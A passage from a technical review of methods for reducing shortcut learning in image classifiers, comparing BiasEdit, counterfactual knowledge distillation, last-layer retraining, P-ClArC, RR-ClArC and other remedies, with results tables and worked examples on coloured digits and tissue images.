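| SoftCon, contrastive training | 0.12% / 100.00% | 39.40% / 99.30% | 23.63% / 97.81% | 25.68% / 94.96% |
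| DeNetDM, varied network depth | 0.01% / 100.00% | 49.13% / 99.07% | 17.04% / 95.37% | 21.70% / 94.78% |
| DFA, the method above called DisEnt | 0.81% / 100.00% | 35.12% / 97.96% | 23.81% / 91.20% | 37.95% / 90.49% |
| SelecMix, blended images | 2.22% / 99.93% | 39.20% / 92.20% | 32.38% / 72.30% | 54.66% / 84.22% |
| BiasAdv, adversarial alterations | 2.88% / 99.97% | 40.66% / 99.06% | 15.41% / 95.12% | 23.59% / 94.02% |
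| BiasEdit | 91.28% / 96.62% | 62.46% / 98.93% | 59.04% / 96.91% | 58.28% / 91.49% |

On conflicting digits, BiasEdit reached 91.28% accuracy, against 0.56% for standard training and at most 2.88% for the other methods. The ceiling cannot exceed 100%, so BiasEdit's recovered share on these images is at least (91.28 − 0.56)/(100 − 0.56) = 91%. The gains on photographs were smaller. On Waterbirds, LfF+BE did better on conflicting images, but its accuracy on aligned images was only 48.37%.

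The other methods were unlikely to succeed here, because training data without conflicting images gives no way to tell which cue is right. BiasEdit gets that information from its pretrained models, which already encode what a 0 looks like in other colours. Its lead was much smaller when the data contained some conflicting images. With 5% conflicting digits, BiasEdit reached 91.72% on conflicting test images, compared with 89.46% for SelecMix and 76.79% for standard training.

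Seo and colleagues also measured how much each kind of edit contributed. The table gives the mean of the accuracies on conflicting and aligned images.

| Added training images | Digits | Faces | Dogs and cats | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.26% | 68.64% | 58.67% | 58.42% |
| Edited shortcuts only | 94.40% | 78.93% | 73.38% | 66.87% |
| Edited classes only | 63.10% | 75.46% | 68.97% | 72.02% |
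| Both | 93.95% | 80.70% | 77.98% | 74.88% |

For the digits, colour edits alone did slightly better than both kinds of edit together. An editing model can easily change a digit's colour, but turning a 3 into a convincing 7 is harder, and a failed edit leaves the image with the wrong label. A few lines of code could have recoloured the digits just as well, but none of the eight methods in the comparison did this. The photographs are therefore a better test of what the editing model adds.

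The gain did not come from having more images, because a random sample of the combined data, no larger than the original training set, still gave 92.70% on the digits. Editing images also worked much better than generating new ones from written descriptions, which gave 69.05% on the digits and 62.02% on the faces, below standard training. The generated faces often differed from the originals in pose and camera angle.

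The method can treat several shortcuts at once. When both gender and age were correlated with smiling in the CelebA faces, it raised worst-group accuracy from 46.90% to 63.41%, compared with 53.75% for the next-best method. The improvement was smaller on photographs of doctors and nurses from the web, where accuracy on conflicting images rose from 43.98% to 53.08% but accuracy on aligned images fell from 92.42% to 88.34%.

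The keyword list can also contain real evidence, so someone should review it before any editing begins. In a classifier for ripe tomatoes, for example, the method would probably choose "red" and produce images of green tomatoes labelled "ripe".

### A teacher who relabels generated images

*Counterfactual knowledge distillation* (CFKD), the method of Bender and colleagues, uses the classifier itself to find the shortcut. The classifier acts as the student, and a teacher judges images that a generator has altered to change the student's prediction. Each round has four steps:

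1. For a training image with label y, the method picks a different class.
2. A diffusion-based generator alters the image until the student predicts the new class, while changing as little else as possible.
3. The teacher compares the two images and decides whether the true class has changed.
4. If it has not, the altered image joins the training set with its old label y, and the student trains again.

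If a student relies on colour, the easiest way to make it predict label 1 for a green 3 with label 0 is to turn the digit red. The teacher still recognises the digit as a 3, so the red 3 joins the training set with label 0. This adds a conflicting image without anyone having to identify colour as the shortcut. The teacher only has to recognise digits or, in the tissue data, tumours.

If an image's true class has changed, the student has responded to real evidence. The paper's description also adds these images to the training data, with their new label, but its formal algorithm adds only images whose class has not changed, which concentrates training on the student's mistakes.

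As with generated test images, a generator trained on biased data might change the cells along with the colour. The teacher would correctly detect that the class had changed, and the student would get either another aligned image or no image. Bender and colleagues chose a generator designed to make small and varied changes, partly to avoid this problem.

CFKD uses its own measure to decide when to stop, *feedback accuracy*, which is the share of altered validation images in which the teacher agrees that the class has changed. If the student relies on colour, ordinary validation accuracy can remain high, but feedback accuracy would be low because changing the colour would be enough to change the student's prediction. The measure does not require conflicting validation images, of which the tissue data have only four.

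The main drawback is the time the method takes from the teacher. One round on the 800 tissue images would require 800 judgements, and the method runs for several rounds. Bender and colleagues consider human feedback impractical for experiments with thousands of images, so they also describe two automatic teachers. The first is a network trained on data without the shortcut, and the second checks whether the alteration falls within the part of the image that matters. A developer who had the data for the first could train the final classifier directly on that data. The second would not help with the coloured digits, because their colour and shape share the same pixels.

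Medical datasets may also be too small to train a generator from scratch. Xing and colleagues address this by adapting a generator pretrained on one collection of chest X-rays to another. Even when they used only 10% of the new collection's training data, the adapted generator could change a patient's apparent sex in a controlled way. They report that the generated X-rays can both reveal a classifier's reliance on a shortcut and reduce it.

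## Repairing a classifier that is already trained

Most of the remedies so far require training the whole network, which takes time and may be impractical if someone else trained the original. The repairs in this section keep most of the trained parameters and change how the network uses its features. They work only if the network has learned shape as well as colour, which a developer can check first with a linear probe.

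### Retraining the last layer

The simplest repair replaces only the last layer. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson named this method Deep Feature Reweighting in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022). The developer trains a network in the standard way, freezes every layer except the last, and fits a new last layer on a separate set with equally many images for every combination of class and colour. Colour does not predict the label in this balanced set, so using it would do little to improve the new layer's predictions. The method needs class and colour labels for the balanced set, but only class labels for the rest of the data.

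The new layer is a logistic regression with an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values and sets the weights of unhelpful features to zero. On Waterbirds, where the balanced set had about 500 images for 2,048 features, worst-group accuracy was 92.9% with the penalty and 87.7% without it. To use more of the data, the researchers fitted the layer ten times on different balanced subsets and averaged the weights.

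In 2022 this performed about as well as the best methods. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA, slightly above group DRO on the first and slightly below it on the second. Kirichenko and colleagues also tested it on digits grouped into five classes, each containing two neighbouring digits and associated with its own colour. A small convolutional network trained with no link between colour and class had a worst-group accuracy of 94.5%, which serves as the upper limit for comparison.

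| Alignment rate | Worst group before | Worst group after | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 85.1% | 93.8% | 93% |
| 90% | 66.0% | 92.6% | 93% |
| 95% | 40.8% | 91.6% | 95% |
| 99.5% | 0.0% | 80.4% | 85% |
| 100% | 0.0% | 77.3% | 82% |

The last row is remarkable because that network was trained without any conflicting images, although its new layer was trained on a balanced set that included them. That set came from a tenth of the original digits, recoloured at random, so it could contain several thousand conflicting images. A developer with that many could probably train a good shape classifier on them directly.

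Some of the shape information may also come from general-purpose features, which a network can learn without using shape to predict the class. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this on images with a simple digit in the top half and a harder picture in the bottom half. When the top half predicted the class perfectly and the bottom half was also a digit, a retrained last layer classified the bottom half with 99% accuracy. It reached 92% when it used features from a network trained only on the simple digits. When the bottom half was a piece of clothing or a vehicle, the two networks' features did about equally well. When the top half matched the class in only 99% or 95% of images, the network trained on the full images had better features for all three kinds of picture. This fits Hermann and Lampinen's evidence that conflicting images help a network retain shape.

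### What the new layer needs

A new last layer can only use information that the network's features already contain. The Waterbirds network had been pretrained on ImageNet. When Kirichenko and colleagues started from random weights instead, retraining the last layer raised worst-group accuracy from 6.9% to just 53.9%, presumably because Waterbirds is too small for a network to learn what birds look like. On the much larger CelebA dataset, the same method reached 85.0% without pretraining.

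Their experiment with texture shows a similar limit. On images whose shape and texture indicate different classes, an ordinary ResNet-50 classified by shape 21.4% of the time. Retraining its last layer on pictures with scrambled textures raised this to 34.0%, while training the whole network on those pictures raised it to 81.4%.

The other condition is having conflicting images that the network has not already fitted. Worst-group accuracy was 92.9% on Waterbirds and 88.3% on CelebA with a balanced set of held-out images, but 90.2% and 80.7% with one taken from the training images. Accuracy was probably lower because the network had memorised the conflicting training images, so their features differed from those of new ones.

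A developer without a separate set can exclude the conflicting images from the first round of training and use them to retrain the last layer. Retraining raised the worst-group accuracy of networks trained this way from 31.9% to 89.9% and from 21.7% to 89.0%. For the symmetric tissue data, however, the balanced set would have only 32 images, so few that the new layer could fit them by chance.

The repair may also be incomplete. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied last-layer retraining to medical data and concluded that it can improve accuracy on the worst group while leaving the classifier susceptible to spurious correlations. Testing the repaired classifier on recoloured images would show how much it still depends on colour.

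### Finding the colour direction

Two other repairs need only one class to have images in both colours. They start by estimating the direction in which the features move when the colour changes, called a *concept activation vector*.

Suppose that a network computes just two features from each of the noisy digits:

h = s·u + c·v, with u = (1, 0) and v = (0.6, 0.8).

Here s is 1 for a digit of 5 or higher and −1 for a lower one, and c is 1 for red and −1 for green. The shape direction u and the colour direction v both have length 1, but the angle between them is 53 degrees, so changing the colour also changes the feature that encodes shape.

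The developer can estimate the colour direction by subtracting the average features of green images from those of red images with the same class label. Within a class, shape is unrelated to colour in these digits, so it cancels out and the difference is 2v. If the images came from both classes, the difference would point along v + 0.35u, which includes shape as well as colour, because 67.5% of the red digits but only 32.5% of the green ones are 5 or higher.

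An older way to obtain the vector is to train a linear classifier to tell red from green and use its weights. The weights give the direction that best separates the colours, which may differ from the direction in which colour moves the features. In the example, the classifier separates the colours best by ignoring shape, so its weights point along (0, 1) instead of (0.6, 0.8). Removing that direction would leave the first feature as s + 0.6c, which still depends on colour.

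Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023), in *From Hope to Safety*, measured how much the method of estimating the vector matters. They added an artefact to each image and compared the average change in the features with the estimated vectors. In a VGG-16 network, the cosine similarity was above 0.9 for vectors based on the correlation between features and artefact labels, and below 0.6 for vectors from linear classifiers and other regression methods. With two colours, the correlation-based vector has the same direction as the difference between the average features for each colour.

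If a simple rule can recolour the images, a developer can also get the colour direction by averaging the changes that recolouring causes in the features. This works even if no class contains both colours.

### Projecting the direction out

P-ClArC, short for Projective Class Artifact Compensation, removes the colour direction from the features of every image. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, introduced it and demonstrated it on coloured digits, among other data. If v has length 1, the new features are

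h′ = (I − vvᵀ)h + vvᵀz.

The first term removes the part of h along v. The second replaces it with the same amount for every image, taken from a reference point z, which is usually the average of the images without the artefact. The method needs colour labels for images from one class, but its basic form needs no further training.

With z set to zero for simplicity, the projection turns the shape direction (1, 0) into (0.64, −0.48), which has length 0.8, so the example loses 20% of its shape signal. In general, the remaining share is the sine of the angle between the shape and colour directions, so an angle of 30 degrees would leave half. Removing the mixed direction v + 0.35u would be worse, because it would keep only 64% of the shape signal and still leave 23% of the colour signal.

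The effect on the predictions can be much larger, because P-ClArC leaves the later layers unchanged. Suppose the last layer has weights (1, 2) and predicts label 1 when the score is positive.

| Image | Features before | Score before | Features after | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red, 5 or higher | (1.6, 0.8) | 3.2 | (0.64, −0.48) | −0.32 |
| Green, 5 or higher | (0.4, −0.8) | −1.2 | (0.64, −0.48) | −0.32 |
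| Red, below 5 | (−0.4, 0.8) | 1.2 | (−0.64, 0.48) | 0.32 |
| Green, below 5 | (−1.6, −0.8) | −3.2 | (−0.64, 0.48) | 0.32 |

Before the projection, the network classifies by colour in every case. Afterwards, colour has no effect, but the network assigns every shape to the wrong class. Refitting the last layer corrects this. For instance, with weights (0.8, −0.6), the scores are 0.8 for the high digits and −0.8 for the low ones. The new layer can be trained on the original biased data, provided that the projection has removed colour, but it cannot restore the lost 20% of the shape signal.

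Delzer and Bender explain that the method can work without refitting in the setting it was designed for, where an artefact such as a watermark appears in only one class. The network already has to classify images without the artefact by other means, and the projection makes every image resemble those. Red and green digits have no neutral colour to project to, because both colours indicate a class, and the same is true of pink and purple tissue images.

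### Penalising sensitivity to the direction

RR-ClArC (Right Reason Class Artifact Compensation), the method of Dreyer and colleagues, leaves the features alone and fine-tunes the layers that follow them. It adds a penalty to the usual loss:

L = L_class + λ (∇ₕ[m · f(h)] · v)².

Here f(h) contains the class scores that the later layers compute from the features h, and m contains one number per class. The product of the gradient and v measures how strongly the scores respond to a small step in the colour direction, as in the section on testing. The earlier layers stay frozen because the colour direction could otherwise change during training. The method needs colour labels for images from one class to estimate v, and class labels for the fine-tuning images.

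When the only later layer is linear and outputs a single score, the gradient is its weight vector. In the example, the weights (1, 2) give a response of 2.2 to the colour direction v, and so a penalty of 4.84λ. A very strong penalty pushes the weights towards a right angle with v, as in (0.8, −0.6), which gives the same result as projecting and then refitting.

The numbers in m determine which classes the penalty affects. Setting them all to 1 can fail with two classes, because one score may rise by as much as the other falls, leaving their sum unchanged. Dreyer and colleagues got better results by choosing 1 or −1 at random for each class and image. The developer can also correct a single class. On ImageNet, Dreyer and colleagues removed a timestamp shortcut from the class "tench" (a fish) without reducing accuracy on classes such as "digital clock", for which similar features are legitimate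 evidence. P-ClArC reduced accuracy on those classes because it changes the features for all classes.

In the test most similar to a colour cast, networks had to sort X-rays of children's hands into five age ranges. Dreyer and colleagues brightened training images from only one age range, so that brightness became a shortcut. The table gives accuracy on the unaltered test images, then with all of them brightened.

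| Network | Ordinary fine-tuning | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 78.8% / 49.8% | 78.9% / 77.4% | 78.8% / 77.7% |
| ResNet-18 | 75.1% / 46.3% | 75.0% / 70.7% | 71.1% / 74.2% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 78.2% / 44.3% | 65.2% / 35.1% | 77.6% / 70.3% |

P-ClArC nearly matched RR-ClArC in one network and did worse than no correction in another. On skin images with a hidden pattern as the shortcut, P-ClArC reduced EfficientNet-B0's accuracy on clean images from 84.2% to 19.7%, while RR-ClArC reduced it to 78.7%. The comparison favours RR-ClArC somewhat, because the researchers fine-tuned the P-ClArC networks before the projection but not after it, and the example above shows how much that can matter. RR-ClArC increased the training time of VGG-16 by about 20%.

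A small gradient does not guarantee that the network ignores colour. The penalty measures the network's response to a tiny step from each training image, while recolouring a digit moves its features much further. If the later layers are non-linear, the scores could barely change near the training images and still differ between red and green digits. Anders and colleagues had raised a related objection to earlier methods that penalise a network's explanations, since a network can produce almost any explanation without changing its predictions. After fine-tuning, a recolouring test can check the effect of the full colour change.

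### Extracting an unbiased subnetwork

A network may also contain a smaller network that depends less on colour. De Moura Matos, Sad Saoud and colleagues (2026), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, look for one by switching off some of the units and leaving all the other parameters unchanged. Their method, BISE, gives each unit (a neuron or filter) a number mᵢ that starts at zero, and keeps the unit on only while mᵢ is at least zero. This on/off switch has no useful gradient, so BISE uses an approximate one to update mᵢ.

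The training objective combines two earlier remedies. One term is the classification loss with the weights w(y, c) from the section on reweighting. The other penalises the mutual information between an image's colour and the output of an extra classifier that predicts the colour from the features. The method computes this term only on conflicting images, because colour and class are too closely linked in the rest. It needs class and colour labels for the whole training set.

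The table gives accuracy on unbiased test sets. The digits have coloured backgrounds, and the photographs are from Corrupted CIFAR-10, where the shortcut is a type of image corruption.

| Data and alignment rate | Standard training | Subnetwork | Subnetwork, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 99% | 88.9% | 96.1% | 98.1% |
| Digits, 99.5% | 75.1% | 92.2% | 96.3% |
| Digits, 99.7% | 66.1% | 90.8% | 95.9% |
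| Photographs, 95% | 47.2% | 55.4% | 57.2% |
| Photographs, 98% | 33.4% | 42.8% | 50.5% |
| Photographs, 99% | 26.9% | 23.1% | 42.4% |
| Photographs, 99.5% | 22.0% | 21.9% | 34.2% |

On the digits, the subnetwork was clearly better than the full network, although the researchers selected it using a validation set. Without that selection, its accuracy at an alignment rate of 99.7% was 88.3% instead of 90.8%. On the photographs, it did not beat the full network at the two highest alignment rates, and the result at 99% varied by 11 points between runs. Fine-tuning helped in every case, but it changes the parameters, so those gains don't show that the full network already contained an unbiased one.

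At an alignment rate of 99% on the digits, choosing units without the image weights or the colour penalty gave 91.9%. The weights alone gave 96.0% and the penalty alone 91.1%, so nearly all of the further gain came from reweighting. The penalty mainly made the method remove more units. Removing units at random or by the size of their weights did not improve on the full network, so making the network smaller was not enough.

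This dependence on reweighting could be a problem for the tissue classifier, because the loss on conflicting images it has already fitted is little help in choosing which units to remove. The method also performed poorly with two shortcuts at once. On digits whose backgrounds had a different colour on each side, it raised average group accuracy only from 58.2% to 60.3%, and to 70.6% after fine-tuning.

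De Moura Matos and colleagues also tried replacing the shortcut labels with the predictions of a network trained for one pass over the training data. On CelebA this raised accuracy from 76.5% to 87.5%, which suggests the method can work without shortcut labels if the network learns the shortcut first.

### Separating mixed features with a sparse autoencoder

Many units respond to several properties, so switching one off to remove colour can also remove shape information. In the 2026 conference paper *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders*, Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues therefore separate the features before removing anything. They use a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that converts the features into a longer list of numbers, most of them close to zero, and then reconstructs the original features from that list. Because only a few numbers are active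 for each image, each is more likely to represent a single property.

The repair has four steps:

1. Train the autoencoder on the features of the training images, which requires no colour labels.
2. Run a small labelled set through it and calculate how strongly each number in the list correlates with the shortcut.
3. Set the most strongly correlated 1% of the numbers to zero.
4. Reconstruct the features and pass them to the original last layer.

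The labelled set must contain equally many examples from every group, or come from a single class, because otherwise the numbers that encode shape would also correlate with the shortcut. The examples used to compute a concept activation vector must meet the same condition for the same reason.

Ahsan and colleagues tested the repair on Waterbirds and on skin images in which coloured bandages appeared with half of the harmless lesions but only 0.5% of the malignant ones. The table gives worst-group accuracy with 25 and then 200 labelled images per group.

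| Data and network | Before | Last-layer retraining | Autoencoder, all groups | Autoencoder, one class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin, ResNet-50 | 33.5% | 20.6% / 73.0% | 74.9% / 74.8% | 74.3% / 74.6% |
| Skin, AlexNet | 38.6% | 47.0% / 66.1% | 52.8% / 58.9% | 51.6% / 57.1% |
| Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | 67.9% | 78.4% / 83.4% | 83.3% / 83.6% | 81.8% / 83.6% |
| Waterbirds, AlexNet | 20.2% | 58.4% / 57.0% | 41.2% / 50.3% | 45.6% / 47.4% |

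The autoencoder's advantage is greatest when labels are scarce. With 25 images per group, retraining the last layer of the ResNet-50 on skin images lowered the worst group's accuracy, while the autoencoder more than doubled it. Labels from one class, 50 images in total, worked almost as well as labels from all four groups. With AlexNet, however, last-layer retraining was better on Waterbirds at both label-set sizes, and on skin images once there were 200 labels per group. The older network's features may be harder to separate.

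P-ClArC and RR-ClArC also estimate their direction from one class, although Ahsan and colleagues believe that no earlier work had addressed the setting with labels from only one class. Their experiments compare the autoencoder with last-layer retraining and subsampling. Comparing it with projecting out a single direction would show whether the autoencoder is worth the extra step, particularly for a colour cast, which may need only one direction. The results on bandages do not show how well the method would separate a colour cast from the tissue beneath it, because a bandage also has edges and a texture.

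## Judging whether a remedy worked

The results so far come from different datasets, networks and tuning procedures, so they don't show which remedy works best. Delzer and Bender come closer to a ranking because they applied five remedies to the same biased networks: last-layer retraining, group DRO, P-ClArC, RR-ClArC and counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD).

### Five remedies on the tissue images

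The table gives test results for the symmetric version of the tissue data, in which both classes are short of conflicting images, and the asymmetric version, in which only the tumour class is.

| Remedy | Symmetric, average group | Symmetric, worst group | Asymmetric, average group | Asymmetric, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 9.2% | 75.4% | 42.1% |
| Last-layer retraining | 63.2% | 23.0% | 81.8% | 60.5% |
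| Group DRO | 72.6% | 53.9% | 81.0% | 75.6% |
| P-ClArC | 72.1% | 62.6% | 81.5% | 65.3% |
| RR-ClArC | 81.3% | 68.7% | 75.1% | 54.9% |
| CFKD | 78.7% | 45.9% | 75.4% | 36.2% |

The ranking of the methods depends on the version of the data and on whether they are compared by average group accuracy or worst-group accuracy. RR-ClArC did best on the symmetric data by both measures, but it had the lowest average on the asymmetric data. CFKD had the second-highest average on the symmetric data, six points above group DRO's, but its worst-group accuracy was lower than group DRO's.

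On the asymmetric data, CFKD lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%, a drop that the average alone would not have shown because it stayed the same. If the same group was worst before and after, the other three gained about two points each.

Each test group has 1,700 patches, so an accuracy near 40% has a standard error of about 1.2 points if the patches are independent. On that assumption, a fall of 5.9 points is unlikely to come from the choice of test images, and the 0.3-point difference between last-layer retraining and P-ClArC is too small to show that either is better. The true uncertainty is larger, because patches from the same slide resemble each other and each version of the data had only one starting network.

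The results table lists no ceiling, so it gives only lower limits on the share of the possible gain that each remedy recovered. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so RR-ClArC recovered at least (81.3 − 55.3)/(100 − 55.3) = 58% on the symmetric data. The best remedy on the asymmetric data recovered at least 26%. The accuracy of CFKD's teacher network would be a natural ceiling, since that network's training data had no shortcut.

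The order is clearer across the whole study, which has nine datasets if the symmetric and asymmetric versions count separately. The mean of average group accuracy over the nine is 64.7% without correction, 68.8% with last-layer retraining, 71.3% with group DRO, 75.2% with P-ClArC, 78.9% with RR-ClArC and 84.1% with CFKD. CFKD had the highest average group accuracy on six of the nine. The nine results are not independent, however, because eight of the datasets are two versions each of four tasks.

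### What each remedy had to work with

The remedies differed in how much information they received as well as in how they worked. Last-layer retraining used 32 tissue images, eight from each group, all from the training set. The biased network already classified these images perfectly, so its loss on them was close to zero and retraining had little to correct. Delzer and Bender chose this design because holding images back from training would have weakened the starting networks for every remedy, and giving one remedy extra images would have favoured it. They accept that this choice probably made last-layer retraining less effective.

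Their follicle images support that explanation. The balanced follicle set had 93 images per group, and the biased network classified only 81.6% of them correctly. Last-layer retraining raised average group accuracy from 72.5% to 82.7%, second only to CFKD. Its low overall ranking therefore largely reflects the shortage of fresh conflicting images. Group DRO was at a similar disadvantage, because it normally trains a network from the beginning but here had to start from networks that had already fitted most of their training images.

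CFKD's teacher had learned the task from balanced data. The method generated four altered versions of each of the 1,000 training and validation images, so the teacher made about 4,000 judgements per dataset. A pathologist might be less accurate than this teacher on generated patches. But CFKD used no group labels, while the other four remedies received correct ones. These two kinds of help can't be measured on a common scale, so the comparison can't separate the quality of a method from the value of the information it received.

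Sidney Bender is also one of CFKD's developers. The study reports that the method failed on the asymmetric tissue data, and its code is public. Still, developers know how to get their own method to work, so a replication by another team would be stronger evidence for CFKD's lead.

Delzer and Bender also repeated the comparison using group labels from SpRAy, which clusters heatmaps. On the asymmetric tissue data, the best average fell from 81.8% to 77.5%. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell from 75.6% to 38.6%, below that of the uncorrected network. A developer without reliable colour labels should expect results closer to these.

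### Choosing which network to keep

Applying a remedy produces many candidate networks, one for each combination of settings and point where training could stop. The developer has to choose one, and the score used to choose it can matter as much as the remedy.

Overall accuracy on biased validation data favours the shortcut. On the symmetric tissue data, the colour rule would score 98%, beating a classifier that is right on 85% of the patches in every group. On balanced data, the colour rule's score would fall to 50%, while the classifier would still score 85%. But a balanced validation set needs colour labels and enough conflicting images, which the developer then can't use for training.

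Choosing on the test set is worse than either. The highest test score is usually due partly to luck on those particular images, so it overstates how well the chosen candidate will do on new ones, and no untouched images remain to measure by how much.

Delzer and Bender selected most of their networks by average group accuracy on the biased validation set. Averaging over groups removes the preference for the shortcut, but the score is very coarse when each conflicting group has only two images. In the symmetric data, one conflicting image changes the score by 12.5 points and one aligned image changes it by about 0.26. The uncorrected tissue classifier had an average group accuracy of 75.0% in validation and 55.3% at test.

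Trying many settings makes the problem worse. For P-ClArC, Delzer and Bender tried 13 positions in the network, two classes from which to estimate the colour direction and two ways of estimating it, which already makes 52 combinations. If 52 candidates each classified conflicting images correctly half the time, independently of one another, there would be a 97% chance that at least one got all four conflicting validation images right. A much better candidate, correct on 80% of conflicting images, would get all four right only 41% of the time. Real candidates share a starting network and many of its errors, so a weak candidate is less likely to get a perfect score by chance than this calculation suggests, but one misclassified image can still make a good candidate lose to a worse one.

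The study contains several such failures. On the follicle images, P-ClArC with correct group labels scored 76.6% after selection. Changing only how it estimated the direction would have given 81.1%. With labels from SpRAy, many of them wrong, the selected network scored 78.3%, so the less accurate labels appeared to work better. For RR-ClArC on the smiling faces, SpRAy labels reduced the result from 68.7% to 57.0%. This was a failure of selection rather than training, because one of the top 20 candidates would have done about as well as the best network with correct labels.

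If a simple rule can recolour the images, a developer can avoid much of this by scoring each candidate on the validation images in both colours. This tests only for reliance on the colour cast, so it can't detect whether a candidate uses some other difference between the hospitals.

### How much the selection rule changes the result

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2021), in *An Investigation of Critical Issues in Bias Mitigation Techniques*, scored candidates with a formula that covers biased and balanced selection as special cases:

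Acc(α) = Σ_g p_g^α A_g / Σ_g p_g^α.

Here p_g is the share of training images in group g, and A_g is the accuracy in that group. With α = 1, each group counts in proportion to its share. With α = 0, all groups count equally, which gives average group accuracy. A negative α gives the rare groups the most weight.

On the symmetric tissue data, the colour rule scores 49^α/(49^α + 1), because each aligned group is 49 times as large as each conflicting one. The classifier that is right on 85% of every group scores 85% whatever α is. A developer would therefore choose the colour rule when α is above about 0.45 and the better classifier when it is below.

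On the CelebA faces, Shrestha and colleagues trained nine networks for each method, combining three learning rates with three strengths of weight decay, and selected the best network at each of seven values of α between −1 and 2. Accuracy on blond men, the rarest group, varied most for group DRO, fixed group weights and RUBi, which gives more weight to images that the shortcut alone can't classify. It varied least for adversarial training and IRM, but neither improved on standard training. So among the methods that use group labels, those that helped the rare group were also the most sensitive to the selection rule.

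Lee, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Evaluation of Debiasing in Image Classification*, proposed selecting networks by the *align-conflict score*, the harmonic mean of the accuracies on aligned and on conflicting validation images. The harmonic mean is high only when both accuracies are high. A network with 99% accuracy on aligned images and 20% on conflicting ones has an ordinary mean of 59.5% but a harmonic mean of 33.3%. The validation images must be labelled as aligned or conflicting, but the training images need not be.

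The table shows test accuracy averaged over standard training and eight debiasing methods. In each row, only the selection rule differs.

| Data and share of conflicting training images | Selected by overall accuracy | Selected by align-conflict score |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits, 0.5% | 32.04% | 41.34% |
| Coloured digits, 5% | 81.27% | 81.46% |
| Waterbirds, 0.5% | 60.77% | 66.40% |
| Waterbirds, 20% | 76.63% | 78.13% |
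| Faces by age, 0.5% | 74.35% | 74.25% |

Changing the rule gained nine points on the most biased digits, as much as many published improvements. It made little difference when conflicting digits were more common, and none on the faces. The score also doesn't make up for a shortage of conflicting validation images, so for the symmetric tissue data, half of it would depend on the same four patches.

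### Earlier comparisons

Many older results came from studies that chose their networks in different ways or did not say how. Lee and colleagues examined four earlier debiasing methods and found that three did not specify a selection rule, while the fourth rebalanced its validation set. For the coloured digits, two of the four methods used convolutional networks and two used fully connected ones. Shrestha and colleagues noted that some papers treated these digits as two classes and others as ten, and that one paper compared a ResNet-50 with an earlier method's ResNet-18 on CelebA without allowing for the difference.

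When both teams ran the methods under common rules, no method was best in every test. In the tests by Lee and colleagues, standard training reached 34.61% accuracy on digits with 0.5% conflicting images, compared with 62.01% for *Learning from Failure* and 66.71% for BiasEnsemble, a later method that strengthens the deliberately biased network. With 20% conflicting images, standard training was the most accurate of the nine methods, at 92.77%. The four earlier studies could not have found this because they tested their methods with at most 5% conflicting images.

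Shrestha and colleagues compared seven methods with standard training. On CelebA, where the shortcut is gender, four improved average group accuracy. On Biased MNIST, a set of digit images with seven shortcuts at once, only *Learning from Failure* improved it, from 42.0% to 56.6%. The same method was the worst on CelebA, at 77.8% against 80.3% for standard training. The team could not reproduce its published CelebA result, because the recommended setting gave 86% accuracy on blond men but low accuracy in the other groups.

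These methods date from 2022 or earlier, and newer ones have since surpassed several of them. But in Delzer and Bender's 2026 comparison, the ranking of the remedies still changed from one dataset to another, and choosing a network using validation data still often missed the best one.

### When another shortcut takes over

Biased MNIST also shows what can happen when a remedy corrects only colour. Each image is a grid of nine cells with the digit in one cell. The seven shortcuts are the digit's colour and position, the background colour, the shape and colour of other objects in the grid, and the pattern and colour of a texture. Each shortcut has its usual value for the digit in 70% of the training images.

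With standard training, accuracy was 35.9 points higher on digits in their usual colour than on other digits. When Shrestha and colleagues weighted the training groups by digit colour, this gap shrank to 3.8 points, which would look like a success if digit colour were the only thing tested. But the gap for the shape of the other objects grew from 30.0 to 36.3 points, and average group accuracy fell from 42.0% to 19.4%.

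Li, Evtimov and colleagues studied the effect in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023) using UrbanCars, a set of composite photographs. The task is to tell city cars, such as hatchbacks, from country cars, such as trucks. Each car has a background and a second object beside it, for instance an alley and a fire hydrant, or a field and a cow. The background and the object each match the type of car in 95% of the training images, independently of each other, so both are mismatched in only 0.25%.

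The first column of the table gives accuracy on images with the same mix as the training set. The other columns give the change in accuracy when the background, the object or both are unusual. "Labels" means that the remedy used information about which images had an unusual background or object.

| Method | Usual mix | Unusual background | Unusual object | Both unusual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 97.6% | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
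| Subsampling, object labels | 93.1% | −60.2 | +2.5 | −62.4 |
| Subsampling, background labels | 92.6% | +1.3 | −36.4 | −35.8 |
| Subsampling, both labels | 71.1% | −4.7 | −0.3 | −6.3 |
| Group DRO, object labels | 95.7% | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 |
| Group DRO, both labels | 91.6% | −10.9 | −3.6 | −16.4 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 96.7% | −2.1 | −2.7 | −5.9 |

Subsampling by object removed the object shortcut but made the loss on unusual backgrounds about four times as large. After balancing, the object no longer predicts the type of car, while the background still predicts it in 95% of images. Subsampling also keeps only 10% of the images, so the network has fewer cars to learn shape from. With labels for both shortcuts, it keeps 1%, which probably explains why accuracy on the usual mix fell to 71.1%.

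Methods that infer the conflicting images from a biased network can give different results depending on how long that network trains. After one pass through the data, a standard network's predictions matched the background in 82.6% of the validation images and the object in 60.6%. After two passes, both figures were about 71%. As a result, Just Train Twice reduced the background gap and widened the object gap when its first network trained for one pass, and did the reverse when it trained for two.

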